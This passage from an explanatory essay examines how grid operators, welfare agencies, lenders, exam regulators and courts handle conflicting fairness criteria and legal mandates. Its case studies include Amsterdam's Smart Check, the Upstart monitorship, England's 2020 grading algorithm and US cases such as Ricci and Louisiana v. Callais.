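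Western Australia has a separate market, also run by AEMO, and its experience shows how hard it is to get the numbers right. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* records three changes to the penalties within five weeks:

1. On 30 October 2025, AEMO raised the priority of certain safety limits and of constraints on the largest failure the grid must withstand, because the software was breaking them.
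2. On 5 November, it changed three other penalties because the software was switching off plants that should have stayed on at their minimum level.
3. On 4 December, it adjusted two of those three again, because the problem persisted in some unusual cases, and returned four of the October values to their old levels.

AEMO made these changes under a rule that allows urgent action to keep the system secure and reliable. It must publish each change with its reasons and must start the formal procedure for amending the algorithm if the problem is not temporary.

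Constraints often conflict in this market. AEMO's *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) reports that the software relaxed at least one constraint in 30 per cent of the five-minute intervals between April and June 2025. Of 9,127 relaxations, 8,817 concerned how fast a plant could increase its output, and 201 concerned limits on the network. Without such a count, outsiders would know the official ranking of constraints but not how often the software relaxed each one.

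AEMO has two advantages that a welfare agency or a court would lack. Most of its breaches are measured in megawatts, so it rarely has to compare people with money in its formula. It also runs the software hundreds of times a day and can see when the wrong constraint gives way. If a bad penalty weight denies someone a benefit, a welfare agency may learn of it only if that person appeals.

### Taking the weights from court damages

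For fairness criteria, it is much less clear where the weights should come from. The ones suggested for FAIM, for example, were its designers' own judgments. Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison (2020), in *Legally grounded fairness objectives*, propose to take them from the legal system instead. They would choose the tool that minimizes the damages a court could be expected to award to people the tool treated wrongly, where "wrongly" means differently from how the court's preferred fairness measure would have treated them. Their formula is

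expected damages = Σₘ P(m) × Σₓ C(ŷ, yₘ),

where P(m) is the probability that the court prefers measure m, ŷ is the tool's decision about person x, yₘ is the decision under measure m, and C is the damages due if the two differ.

Suppose lawyers think there is a 60 per cent chance that a court would require equal false positive rates and a 40 per cent chance that it would require equal positive predictive values. Each wrong decision would cost 1,000 in damages. Tool A would make 50 wrong decisions under the first standard and 20 under the second, so its expected damages are 0.6 × 50,000 + 0.4 × 20,000 = 38,000. Tool B would make 10 and 45, so its expected damages are 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 45,000 = 24,000. B is therefore the better choice under this method.

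This approach is attractive because it measures every kind of breach in money, using amounts that come from courts, whose job includes valuing harm. Holden-Sim and colleagues admit that courts have biases, but consider them more accountable than a technical team working alone.

They tested the idea on the COMPAS data by training a new model and choosing a separate cutoff for each race, while keeping the total number of people flagged close to a target.

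| | One cutoff for everyone | Cutoffs chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 23.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 16.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 6.2 points | 15.4 points |
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.7% |

Two gaps nearly closed and the third more than doubled. But the result is weak evidence of what courts want, because the test used no real damages, and the published procedure leaves out the probabilities P(m) and adds up the costs for all three measures. Holden-Sim and colleagues note that equal selection rates and equal false positive rates favour roughly the same cutoffs, so including both in full counts that preference twice and predictive value once. *Yielding Fairness* has a similar issue, since a case that counts against two criteria adds to the penalty twice unless the designer merges the criteria.

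The made-up costs also determined whether a compromise was worthwhile. In one scenario, only changes from low to high risk had a cost, and the cutoffs with the lowest cost lay between those that best satisfied false positive rates and those that best satisfied predictive value. In another, only changes from high to low risk had a cost, and compromising was worse than choosing either measure.

To use the method properly, a developer would need to know which measure a court prefers and how much it would award. Holden-Sim and colleagues call these quantities "unknown but well-defined" and suggest asking lawyers. Lawyers do estimate awards, but a court may have no preferred measure, because courts in American employment cases do not ask which error rate should be equal. A lawyer could honestly answer that the court would probably prefer none of the three measures, and the formula has no term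 for that answer. Holden-Sim and colleagues acknowledge that most legal systems do not explicitly use formal fairness measures, and treat this as a reason to question lawyers carefully.

Damages are also an imperfect measure of harm. If they replace lost wages, wrongly rejecting a surgeon counts for more than wrongly rejecting a cleaner, even though the cleaner may be less able to bear the loss. The awards a developer could learn from also cover only people who discovered the problem, sued and won.

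The method may create some of the liability it is meant to reduce. It produced cutoffs of 0.54 for one race and 0.41 for the other, and using different cutoffs by race is likely to be disparate treatment under American employment law. The formula could include damages for that too, but it would then allow an employer to break the ban whenever paying the damages was cheaper than complying. If the ban is a hard constraint, the employer may not break it even then.

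## What do engineers and agencies choose when the law leaves the conflict open?

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) write in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that when a law forbids discrimination without naming a measure, the algorithm's designer often chooses one. They infer this from the number of competing definitions, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove that it happens. Three well-documented cases, from welfare, lending and education, allow a closer look.

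### Amsterdam's welfare check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved an investigation. Caseworkers were making that decision, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and payments may be late during the investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found a problem, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than caseworkers achieved.

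Dutch law did not specify how Amsterdam should measure bias. The Interior Ministry commissioned a guide to non-discriminatory design in 2021, and the city wrote its own fairness handbook in 2022. But Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e, 2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists often remain unsure how far statistical methods match the legal test for discrimination.

The first version of the model looked different depending on the measure:

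| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose the third, which Lighthouse Reports calls the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the second as too focused on the model's efficiency.

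The third measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but it divides by the whole group, including people who needed investigating and whom the model therefore could not have flagged wrongly. This makes it more lenient in this case. The figures in the table imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. If the city had brought the third measure down to 13.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, the model would still have wrongly flagged about 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with about 26 per cent of the Dutch ones.

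The theorems show that certain measures cannot all be equal across groups, but several gaps can shrink together. They therefore do not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that it is "mathematically guaranteed" that reducing bias by one measure increases it by another. If the city had flagged 35 per cent of each group, and 60 per cent of the flags in each had been right, the first three rows of the table would have been equal across groups and only the two error rates would have differed. In practice, the city narrowed one gap while widening another, but this trade-off was not mathematically necessary.

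### Reweighting the data

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model's 15 inputs did not include nationality or sex, but it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

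The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not fix this. They changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakens any link the model can learn between needing an investigation and characteristics that correlate with nationality.

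The correction worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants had nearly the same share of wrong flags. But the team corrected only for nationality. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model can be balanced for migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women.

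The city then tried the model on about 1,600 live applications in 2023. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national algorithm register, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August. The pattern of errors changed again:

| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
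| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The model also sent more people for investigation than before, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model's cutoff was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff would easily have prevented the extra investigations.

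The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a gap of 22 per cent or more between the sexes would occur about one time in six even if the model treated them alike. It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes people reviewing the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, so no comparison was possible.

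### Who decided in Amsterdam

City officials chose the measure and consulted widely before the pilot. Their data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. It first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. The city accepted some of its advice, using fewer variables and dropping age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a description of the project, accurately credits the council with "valuable input" but omits that its main advice was to end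 the project. By then, the City of Amsterdam (2024) had repealed the ordinance behind the council, after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly.

The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin, after it had been in development for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said they were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

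After the pilot, the project's manager said the city could not "definitely" claim that the model did not discriminate. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and later told the council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

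Stopping the pilot left bias in the process, because the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said the decision was "a bit like no decision". Nobody had set a limit on how biased the caseworkers could be, so the city could accept from them the same pattern of errors that had helped end the pilot. There is still a case for the alderman's decision, because the model offered no clear gain in accuracy and the city would struggle to defend using a tool it had just tested and found biased.

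### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart runs an American lending platform whose model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data led to higher prices for people who had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organization, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm was to test the model for adverse impact and look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness".

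Upstart had already changed its treatment of colleges before the testing began. It stopped grouping them by average admission-test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that "minority serving institutions" equalled other colleges on average. A college 10 per cent above the average for its own type counted as 10 per cent above the overall average. The US Employment Service once converted job-test scores in a similar way, but it adjusted individuals' scores according to their race.

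The monitor found that the model approved black applicants at less than 90 per cent of the rate for white applicants. That threshold was the monitor's own and is stricter than the four-fifths rule. American credit law, like employment law, may then require a less discriminatory alternative that still serves the lender's legitimate business needs. So the monitor looked for one by trying many combinations of variables and settings, and ruled out any that would create a significant new disparity for another group.

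Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two candidates. "Error" here is Upstart's own measure of how badly a model predicts default and early repayment together.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval rate for black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 90% of the white rate |
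| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either alternative would have raised its direct revenue. The losses would have fallen on the banks and investors who supply the money, and Upstart feared they would take it elsewhere. However, the profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right. The monitor knew they were not, and thought the model overpredicted defaults.

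### How much accuracy is too much to lose?

The monitor would have recommended Model 2 and rejected Model 4. It reasoned that nobody knows exactly how well a model will perform on new borrowers. It tested Upstart's model on five portions of the data and calculated a 68 per cent chance that the average error was within about 10 points of its estimate. The monitor argued that Upstart, by using the model, had accepted any performance in that range, so an alternative whose average error also fell within it should count as good enough.

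Upstart compared the two models directly. Suppose its model has errors of 990, 1,000 and 1,010 on three sets of data, and an alternative has errors of 995, 1,005 and 1,015 on the same sets. The alternative is 5 points worse on every set, so Upstart would conclude that it really is less accurate. The monitor would reply that a 5-point difference is small because the original model's error varies by more than that between sets.

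Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. But even a real difference can be too small to matter, and the monitor had some evidence that this difference was. It trained a simplified version of the model and an alternative on older loans. The alternative was worse by 8.9 points on loans from the same period, but by only 0.4 on loans from the following quarter, where it did better on two of five portions. The monitor treated this result cautiously, partly because it had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables. It also found that Model 2 predicted default alone about as well as Upstart's model.

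Under the monitor's standard, though, running more tests narrows the acceptable range, because it makes the estimate of average error more precise. The monitor estimated that with 15 tests instead of five, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5. Model 2, at 4.8, would then have only just passed, and a still narrower range would have excluded it, even though neither model had changed. The monitor thought the 5-point range was probably too narrow, because the extra tests were not fully independent. Still, how much accuracy a lender should give up depends on what the loss would cost it, which statistical uncertainty does not measure.

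No court or agency had set a threshold. Under official guidance on credit discrimination, the test is whether a business need can "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less harmful method, and the monitor knew of no decision applying this test to a comparable case. The monitor thought a court might well accept its approach, but admitted that a court could also require an alternative to be as accurate as the original.

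Upstart replaced the model before the monitor had finished its analysis, so the monitor could only recommend its method for future versions. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 90 per cent threshold for starting a search. Upstart rejected the one on accuracy, and the parties reached an impasse. Upstart says the proposal would have unacceptably compromised its models, and that its own approach could substantially reduce disparities. The monitor did not check that claim.

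The monitor warned that if an alternative has to match the original's score on the chosen measure of accuracy exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and even an elaborate testing programme may become "window-dressing". This seems right, because engineers build the original to score as well as possible on that measure, so most alternatives will score lower. Upstart also proposed a special credit programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, which American credit law permits. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it, without commenting on its merits.

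Upstart made the final choice itself. The monitor could test and recommend, but only a court or a regulator could have ordered the company to give up accuracy.

### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020, England's education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. These included GCSEs, taken at about 16, and A levels, which decide many university places. The *Executive summary* (2020) from Ofqual, the country's exam regulator, describes the government's promise that each pupil would get a grade based on what they would most likely have achieved. On 31 March, Williamson also formally directed Ofqual to maintain standards as far as possible, which meant keeping national results close to those of earlier years.

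The two instructions conflict even if everyone's predictions are perfect. Suppose each of 100 pupils has a 60 per cent chance of a B and a 40 per cent chance of a C. In an exam, about 60 would get a B and 40 a C. But each pupil's most likely grade is a B, so a regulator that gives pupils their most likely grade has to award 100 Bs. To keep the national results normal, it must give 40 pupils a C even though each of them was more likely to get a B.

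Ofqual asked each school to grade every pupil in every subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. Teachers' grades were much higher overall than previous years' results. The example shows that this could happen without dishonesty, although some teachers probably also gave pupils the benefit of the doubt.

The algorithm put national standards first. For most classes, it ignored the teachers' grades and predicted what share of a school's pupils would get each grade in the subject:

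predicted share = C + r(q − p).

Here C is the share of the school's pupils who got the grade in recent years. The share of this year's pupils expected to get it, based on their previous exam results, is q, and p is the same measure for the earlier pupils. The proportion of this year's pupils with previous results available is r. The algorithm then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

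Say a school has 20 pupils taking chemistry, and 10 per cent of its pupils usually get an A. Earlier results are available for all of this year's pupils and suggest that 25 per cent of them should get an A, compared with 20 per cent of pupils in previous years. The predicted share is 10 + (25 − 20) = 15 per cent, so the top three pupils get an A. The fourth does not, however good that pupil's work is and whatever grade the teacher expected. A brilliant pupil at a school with no history of top grades could get a much lower grade than their work deserved.

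Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) has separate rules for schools with few entries in a subject. In the smallest classes, pupils kept the grades their teachers gave them, because a handful of past results is a poor basis for a prediction. This was statistically sensible, but those pupils avoided the downgrading, and small classes are more common in private schools.

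Ofqual (2020) reports that it had consulted teachers' groups, school leaders, exam boards and groups representing students, and had set up a panel of statistical and assessment experts. It also made choices within the minister's limit. Shortly before results day, Ofqual (2020) told a parliamentary committee that it had decided to "err on the side of leniency" wherever it had an option, and that it expected results to rise by about 2 per cent at A level and 1 per cent at GCSE.

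When A-level results came out on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered about 39 per cent of the grades schools had submitted, mostly by one grade. Pupils lost university places and protested. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual stopped using the algorithm as the sole basis for grades. Every pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

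This reversed the ranking of the two requirements within days. Stacey (2020) reported in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* that the share of A-level grades at A or A* had risen by 13 percentage points, and the share of GCSE grades at 4 or above by 9 points. The direction required stable standards only "as far as is possible", so it was never a hard constraint, but grades rose so much that most of the stability it was meant to protect was lost.

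The generous 2020 grades also caused a problem for later years. Pupils in 2021 would compete with those of 2020 for some of the same places, so a sudden return to normal grading would have put the 2021 pupils at a disadvantage. In *Grading GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2021*, Ofqual planned for results that year to look very similar to those of 2020, and called this "generosity at a level never before contemplated". The government later cancelled the 2021 exams too.

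### Did the engineers decide by default?

Engineers did not settle the main conflict on their own in any of the three cases. A minister told Ofqual to protect standards, and the government and Ofqual later abandoned that priority together. Upstart's refusal was a business decision made after extended discussions with the monitor. Amsterdam's officials deliberately chose a measure and explained why, and an alderman ended the project against the team's wishes.

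The claim is more accurate for the details, which sometimes mattered as much as the main choice. Amsterdam decided to equalize wrong flags, but the result for parents depended on which groups the team thought to check. The cutoff of 0.56 helped determine how many people faced an investigation. In the Upstart case, whether Model 2 counted as accurate enough could have depended on how many times someone tested the original. Ofqual's rule for small classes determined which pupils the minister's instruction would affect. All of these look like technical settings, and people outside the projects had little chance to object to them beforehand.

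We also cannot assume that elected politicians usually make the main choice. IJmker complained that Amsterdam had never settled, as a matter of policy, questions such as "What is bias?" Officials answered that question when they chose the measure, and the elected council had no vote on it.

The choices in these cases were probably more deliberate than most, since choices that nobody notices leave few documents to study. Amsterdam published its work, Upstart opened its model to outsiders, and the exam grades affected a whole country at once. In contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. When nobody measures the error rates, the model's training data and cutoff determine which groups bear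 the mistakes, without anyone having chosen.

The English decision may also have collapsed so quickly because its effects were easy to see. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their grades within hours of each other and could compare them with the grades their teachers had expected. A rejected borrower cannot know that Model 2 would have approved the loan, and a welfare applicant under investigation cannot tell whether different weights would have prevented the investigation.

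## How do courts resolve conflicting mandates?

When two laws conflict and someone sues, a judge has to decide which one gives way. Judges first try to read the laws together, so that both keep some effect. If one law closes every public park at sunset and another requires the city to hold an evening concert in its main park, a judge will probably treat the concert as an exception. When no such reading works, most legal systems use some version of these rules:

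- **Higher law beats lower law.** A constitution overrides a statute, and a statute overrides an agency's regulation.
- **Later law beats earlier law.** Legislatures can change their minds, so the newest instruction counts.
- **Specific law beats general law.** Lawmakers who wrote a rule for one situation probably thought harder about that situation.

These rules fairly often fail to settle a conflict. When a later general law conflicts with an earlier specific one, for example, one rule favors the later law and another favors the more specific one. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), a 1934 law gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, while a 1972 law banned racial discrimination in federal employment. The US Supreme Court kept the preference because it was specific and Congress had given no clear sign of wanting to repeal it.

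Sometimes neither law is more specific. If one law bans lorries at night and another permits food deliveries at any hour, a food lorry at midnight falls under both. If a single act contained the welfare office's three rules, they would have the same rank and date and would cover the same 12 applicants, so a judge would have to choose among them on other grounds, unless the legislature had ranked them, as Congress did for shortages of food aid.

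The rule that higher law prevails is the most secure, but it only helps once judges know what the higher law requires. In the hardest cases, the parties disagree about what it requires.

### A clash between two environmental laws

The Clean Water Act of 1972 provides that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall approve" a state's request to run its own water-pollution permit program if the state meets nine criteria. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, every federal agency "shall" ensure that its actions are not likely to jeopardize an endangered species.

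Arizona applied to take over the permits in 2002. Regional staff at the Fish and Wildlife Service, which protects endangered species, feared that the state would issue more permits and so encourage building in the habitats of a pygmy-owl and a rare cactus. Unlike federal officials, state officials would not have to consult the service about such effects. The EPA replied that it had no power to refuse for any reason outside the nine criteria.

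The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007, reproduced on FindLaw). Five of the nine justices sided with the EPA. They accepted that an agency "cannot simultaneously obey" both commands as written. The species law was passed a year later, but they refused to let it override the earlier law for that reason, because courts do not presume that Congress has repealed a law unless Congress makes that clear. They also worried that, because the species law covers almost everything an agency does, reading it broadly would add a condition to every statute that orders an agency to act.

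The majority relied instead on a 1986 regulation that applied the species law to actions involving "discretionary" federal control. The EPA had no discretion once Arizona met the nine criteria, so the duty to protect species did not apply. The majority accepted this reading under *Chevron* (1984), a precedent that required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

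Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed to *TVA v. Hill* (1978), in which the Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save a three-inch fish, finding that Congress had given endangered species "first priority". The majority answered that building the dam had been discretionary. Stevens also denied, with some justification, that the regulation reconciled the two laws. If the duty to protect species does not apply whenever another statute orders an agency to act, the species law always gives way in such a conflict.

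The EPA may not have had to break either law. The Fish and Wildlife Service's final opinion was that the transfer would not jeopardize any species, so by the government's own account the EPA could obey both commands. But the service had reasoned partly that Congress, not the EPA, was responsible for the lost protection, which comes close to assuming the answer. There was already a procedure for real conflicts, under which an agency whose plan would jeopardize a species can adopt an alternative, drop the plan or ask a Cabinet-level committee for an exemption. The ruling removed mandatory actions from that procedure.

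The decision could have little further effect on water permits, because 46 states had already taken over the programme when Mapes (2019) discussed it in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife*. Mapes thought the effects on endangered species beyond water permits could be "tremendous", because so many other statutes order agencies to act.

### Who resolves a contradiction now?

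*Scialabba v. Cuellar de Osorio* (2014) concerned a contradiction within one sentence of a statute. Someone who sponsors a relative for an American visa can often include the relative's children, but only while they are under 21. The wait can last decades, so many children turn 21 before it ends. A 2002 law provided that their applications would "automatically be converted to the appropriate category" and keep their place in the queue. The sentence's opening words seemed to cover every such child, but many of them, such as the original sponsor's nephews and nieces, needed a new sponsor to have a category to move into. The immigration authorities therefore applied the provision only to those who could switch without a new sponsor.

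The Court upheld this by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed on why. Justice Kagan, writing for three justices, thought the two halves of the provision conflicted and the agency could reasonably choose between them. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Scalia saw no real conflict. Roberts added that if there had been one, resolving it would have been "not statutory construction but legislative choice", which *Chevron* did not let agencies make. The dissenters thought the law covered all the children.

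Ten years later, Roberts wrote the opinion in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they no longer have to accept it just because the statute is ambiguous. If the conflict over Arizona's permits came up for the first time today, judges would have to find the best reading of the two laws. The 2007 ruling still stands because *Loper Bright* left earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* in place.

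Congress can still let an agency choose between conflicting mandates, provided it does so in the statute. A clause like the one requiring Australia's grid operator to set priorities among its constraints would leave the ranking to officials, within limits that a court would enforce. Without such a clause, *Loper Bright* moves the decision from agencies to judges, but it provides no rule for resolving two irreconcilable commands. If Roberts was right in 2014, choosing between them is a job for the legislature, but a court still has to give judgment for one side.

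### The New Haven firefighters

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer broke Title VII's ban on disparate treatment while trying to avoid breaking its ban on unjustified disparate impact.

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The Supreme Court gives the results by race:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the lieutenant exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
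| Passed | 25 (58%) | 6 (32%) | 3 (20%) |
| Took the captain exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |

All the black and Hispanic pass rates were far below four-fifths of the white rate. The promotions would have been even more unequal, because the city had to fill each vacancy from the top three names left on the list. For the eight lieutenant vacancies, the city could consider only the top ten candidates, all of whom were white. For the seven captain vacancies, it could consider only the top nine, of whom seven were white and two were Hispanic.

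Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the exam results, and others threatened to sue if it did not. The city threw the results out. Frank Ricci, one of the firefighters who then sued, has dyslexia and had spent more than $1,000 to buy study materials and pay a neighbour to read them onto tape.

Five justices held that the city had treated the successful candidates worse because of their race, so it needed a legal excuse. They considered several rules for when fear of a disparate-impact claim could be one:

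- **Never.** This was the firefighters' first proposal. The Court rejected it because Congress had banned both kinds of discrimination, and judges should give effect to both where they can.
- **Only if the test really was unlawful.** The Court thought this would bring voluntary compliance "to a near standstill", since an employer can rarely be certain before a trial.
- **Whenever the employer acts in good faith.** The city and the federal government wanted this. The Court feared that employers would discard good tests at the first sign of a racial gap, which would amount to a quota system.
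- **If the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.** The Court adopted this rule, which it took from constitutional cases about remedies for past discrimination.

New Haven failed the test because the Court found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative. Without such evidence, a large gap in pass rates was enough to start a lawsuit but not to win one. The consultants who wrote the exams had interviewed officers, ridden along with them and made sure that minority firefighters were overrepresented in the research. The city paid the consultants $100,000 but never asked for the technical report on the results that their contract provided for. The city's contract with the firefighters' union set the written exam at 60 per cent of the score and the oral exam at 40 per cent. A different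 weighting would have let the city consider black candidates, but the city had no evidence that it would be equally valid.

The Court did not reach this result through any of the usual ranking rules. The rule that a later law overrides an earlier one would have favoured the city, because Congress wrote the ban on disparate impact into the statute in 1991, 27 years after the ban on disparate treatment. The Court instead called the older ban the statute's "original, foundational prohibition" and required strong evidence before the newer one could override it. In support, it noted that Congress had separately forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race.

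Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, did not think the two bans conflicted. In her view, an employer that drops a test because it has good reason to doubt the test's validity is not acting because of race. The majority's rule is harder on employers but easier to defend to a candidate who has spent months studying. Its weakness is that it leaves unclear how strong the employer's evidence must be. If a city's lawyers put the chance of losing a disparate-impact case at 60 per cent, the city has more than a good-faith belief and less than certainty, and the opinion does not settle whether that is enough to justify dropping the test.

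The Court also distinguished between designing a test and discarding its results. Before anyone takes the test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of all races. The distinction matters for software because a developer can compare several models before using any on real applicants. But the Court was discussing exams and did not decide how far a developer may let results by race guide the choice of a model.

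It also decided the case on the statute alone, avoiding the constitutional question. Justice Scalia warned in a separate opinion that the Court would one day have to decide whether a ban on disparate impact is compatible with equal protection. The Court has not yet decided that question for employment, but it has gone further on voting.

### Louisiana's congressional map

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act bans voting rules that result in members of a racial group having "less opportunity" than others to elect representatives of their choice. Congress added this language in 1982, after the Supreme Court had made it much harder to win without proof of deliberate discrimination. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the section could require a state to draw a district where minority voters were the majority. Challengers had to show that the minority group was large and compact enough to form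 a majority in a district, that its members tended to vote alike, and that white voters usually voted together to defeat their candidates. They then had to show that, considering all the circumstances, elections were not equally open to the minority group.

However, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection strictly limits maps in which race is the main consideration. States therefore had to pay some attention to race but not too much. For more than 30 years, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that complying with the Voting Rights Act could justify drawing a district by race. It let a state rely on a "strong basis in evidence" that the Act required the district, much as *Ricci* did for employers.

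In 2022 Louisiana's legislature adopted a congressional map in which one of the six districts was majority-black. A federal judge held that the map probably violated the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a second such district. The legislature then added a second majority-black district, running about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Another federal court held that the new map was unconstitutional because race had determined its shape.

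Part of the difficulty came from the legislature's effort to protect an incumbent, which no law required. The first group of challengers had proposed a second majority-black district in a different part of the state. The legislature chose the longer district because the challengers' plan would have put Julia Letlow, a Republican member of Congress, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans.

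On 29 April 2026, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), six justices held that the new map was unconstitutional. They did not say that the Act was invalid. Justice Alito's opinion reinterpreted it so that the conflict disappeared, in four steps:

1. The Fifteenth Amendment, which protects the right to vote from racial discrimination, bars only deliberate discrimination.
2. Congress may enforce that right but may not change it, and a ban on disparate impact alone would change it.
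3. Courts should therefore find a violation of section 2 only when the evidence supports "a strong inference" that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.
4. Nobody had produced such evidence about Louisiana's first map, so the Act never required a second majority-black district, and Louisiana had no sufficient reason to draw one by race.

The Court kept the *Gingles* framework but made every part of it harder to meet. Challengers must now offer an alternative map drawn without race as a criterion, and it must achieve all the state's lawful aims, including partisan ones, at least as well as the state's map. They must show that black and white voters differ in ways that party loyalty cannot explain. Past discrimination counts for much less than evidence of present, intentional discrimination.

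Alito explained the new standard with the example of mapmaking software. The legislature gives the software its criteria and priorities, such as compact districts, unbroken counties, safe seats for incumbents or an advantage for one party. Minority voters are entitled to whatever opportunity results from those criteria, "nothing less and nothing more". If a state's own criteria yield many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, a court may infer that it did so because of race.

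This gives the legislature much control over what challengers can prove. Suppose a state wants five of its six seats to be safely Republican, and its black voters overwhelmingly support Democrats. A second majority-black district would almost certainly elect a second Democrat. No map can include that district and also achieve the partisan goal, so the challengers face two conditions they cannot both meet, one of which the state chose. They also cannot challenge the partisan goal itself in federal court, because the Supreme Court ruled out such challenges in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019).

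Justice Kagan, dissenting for three justices, used an invented state to describe a similar danger. Its round central district is 90 per cent black, and the five districts around it are 90 per cent white. The legislature cuts the central district into six slices and puts one in each of six new districts. If all the districts have equal populations, black residents go from 90 per cent of one district to about 23 per cent of every district, and white voters outvote them everywhere. Kagan argued that the new test would not prevent this. A state, she wrote, "need do nothing more than announce a partisan gerrymander" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*, 2026).

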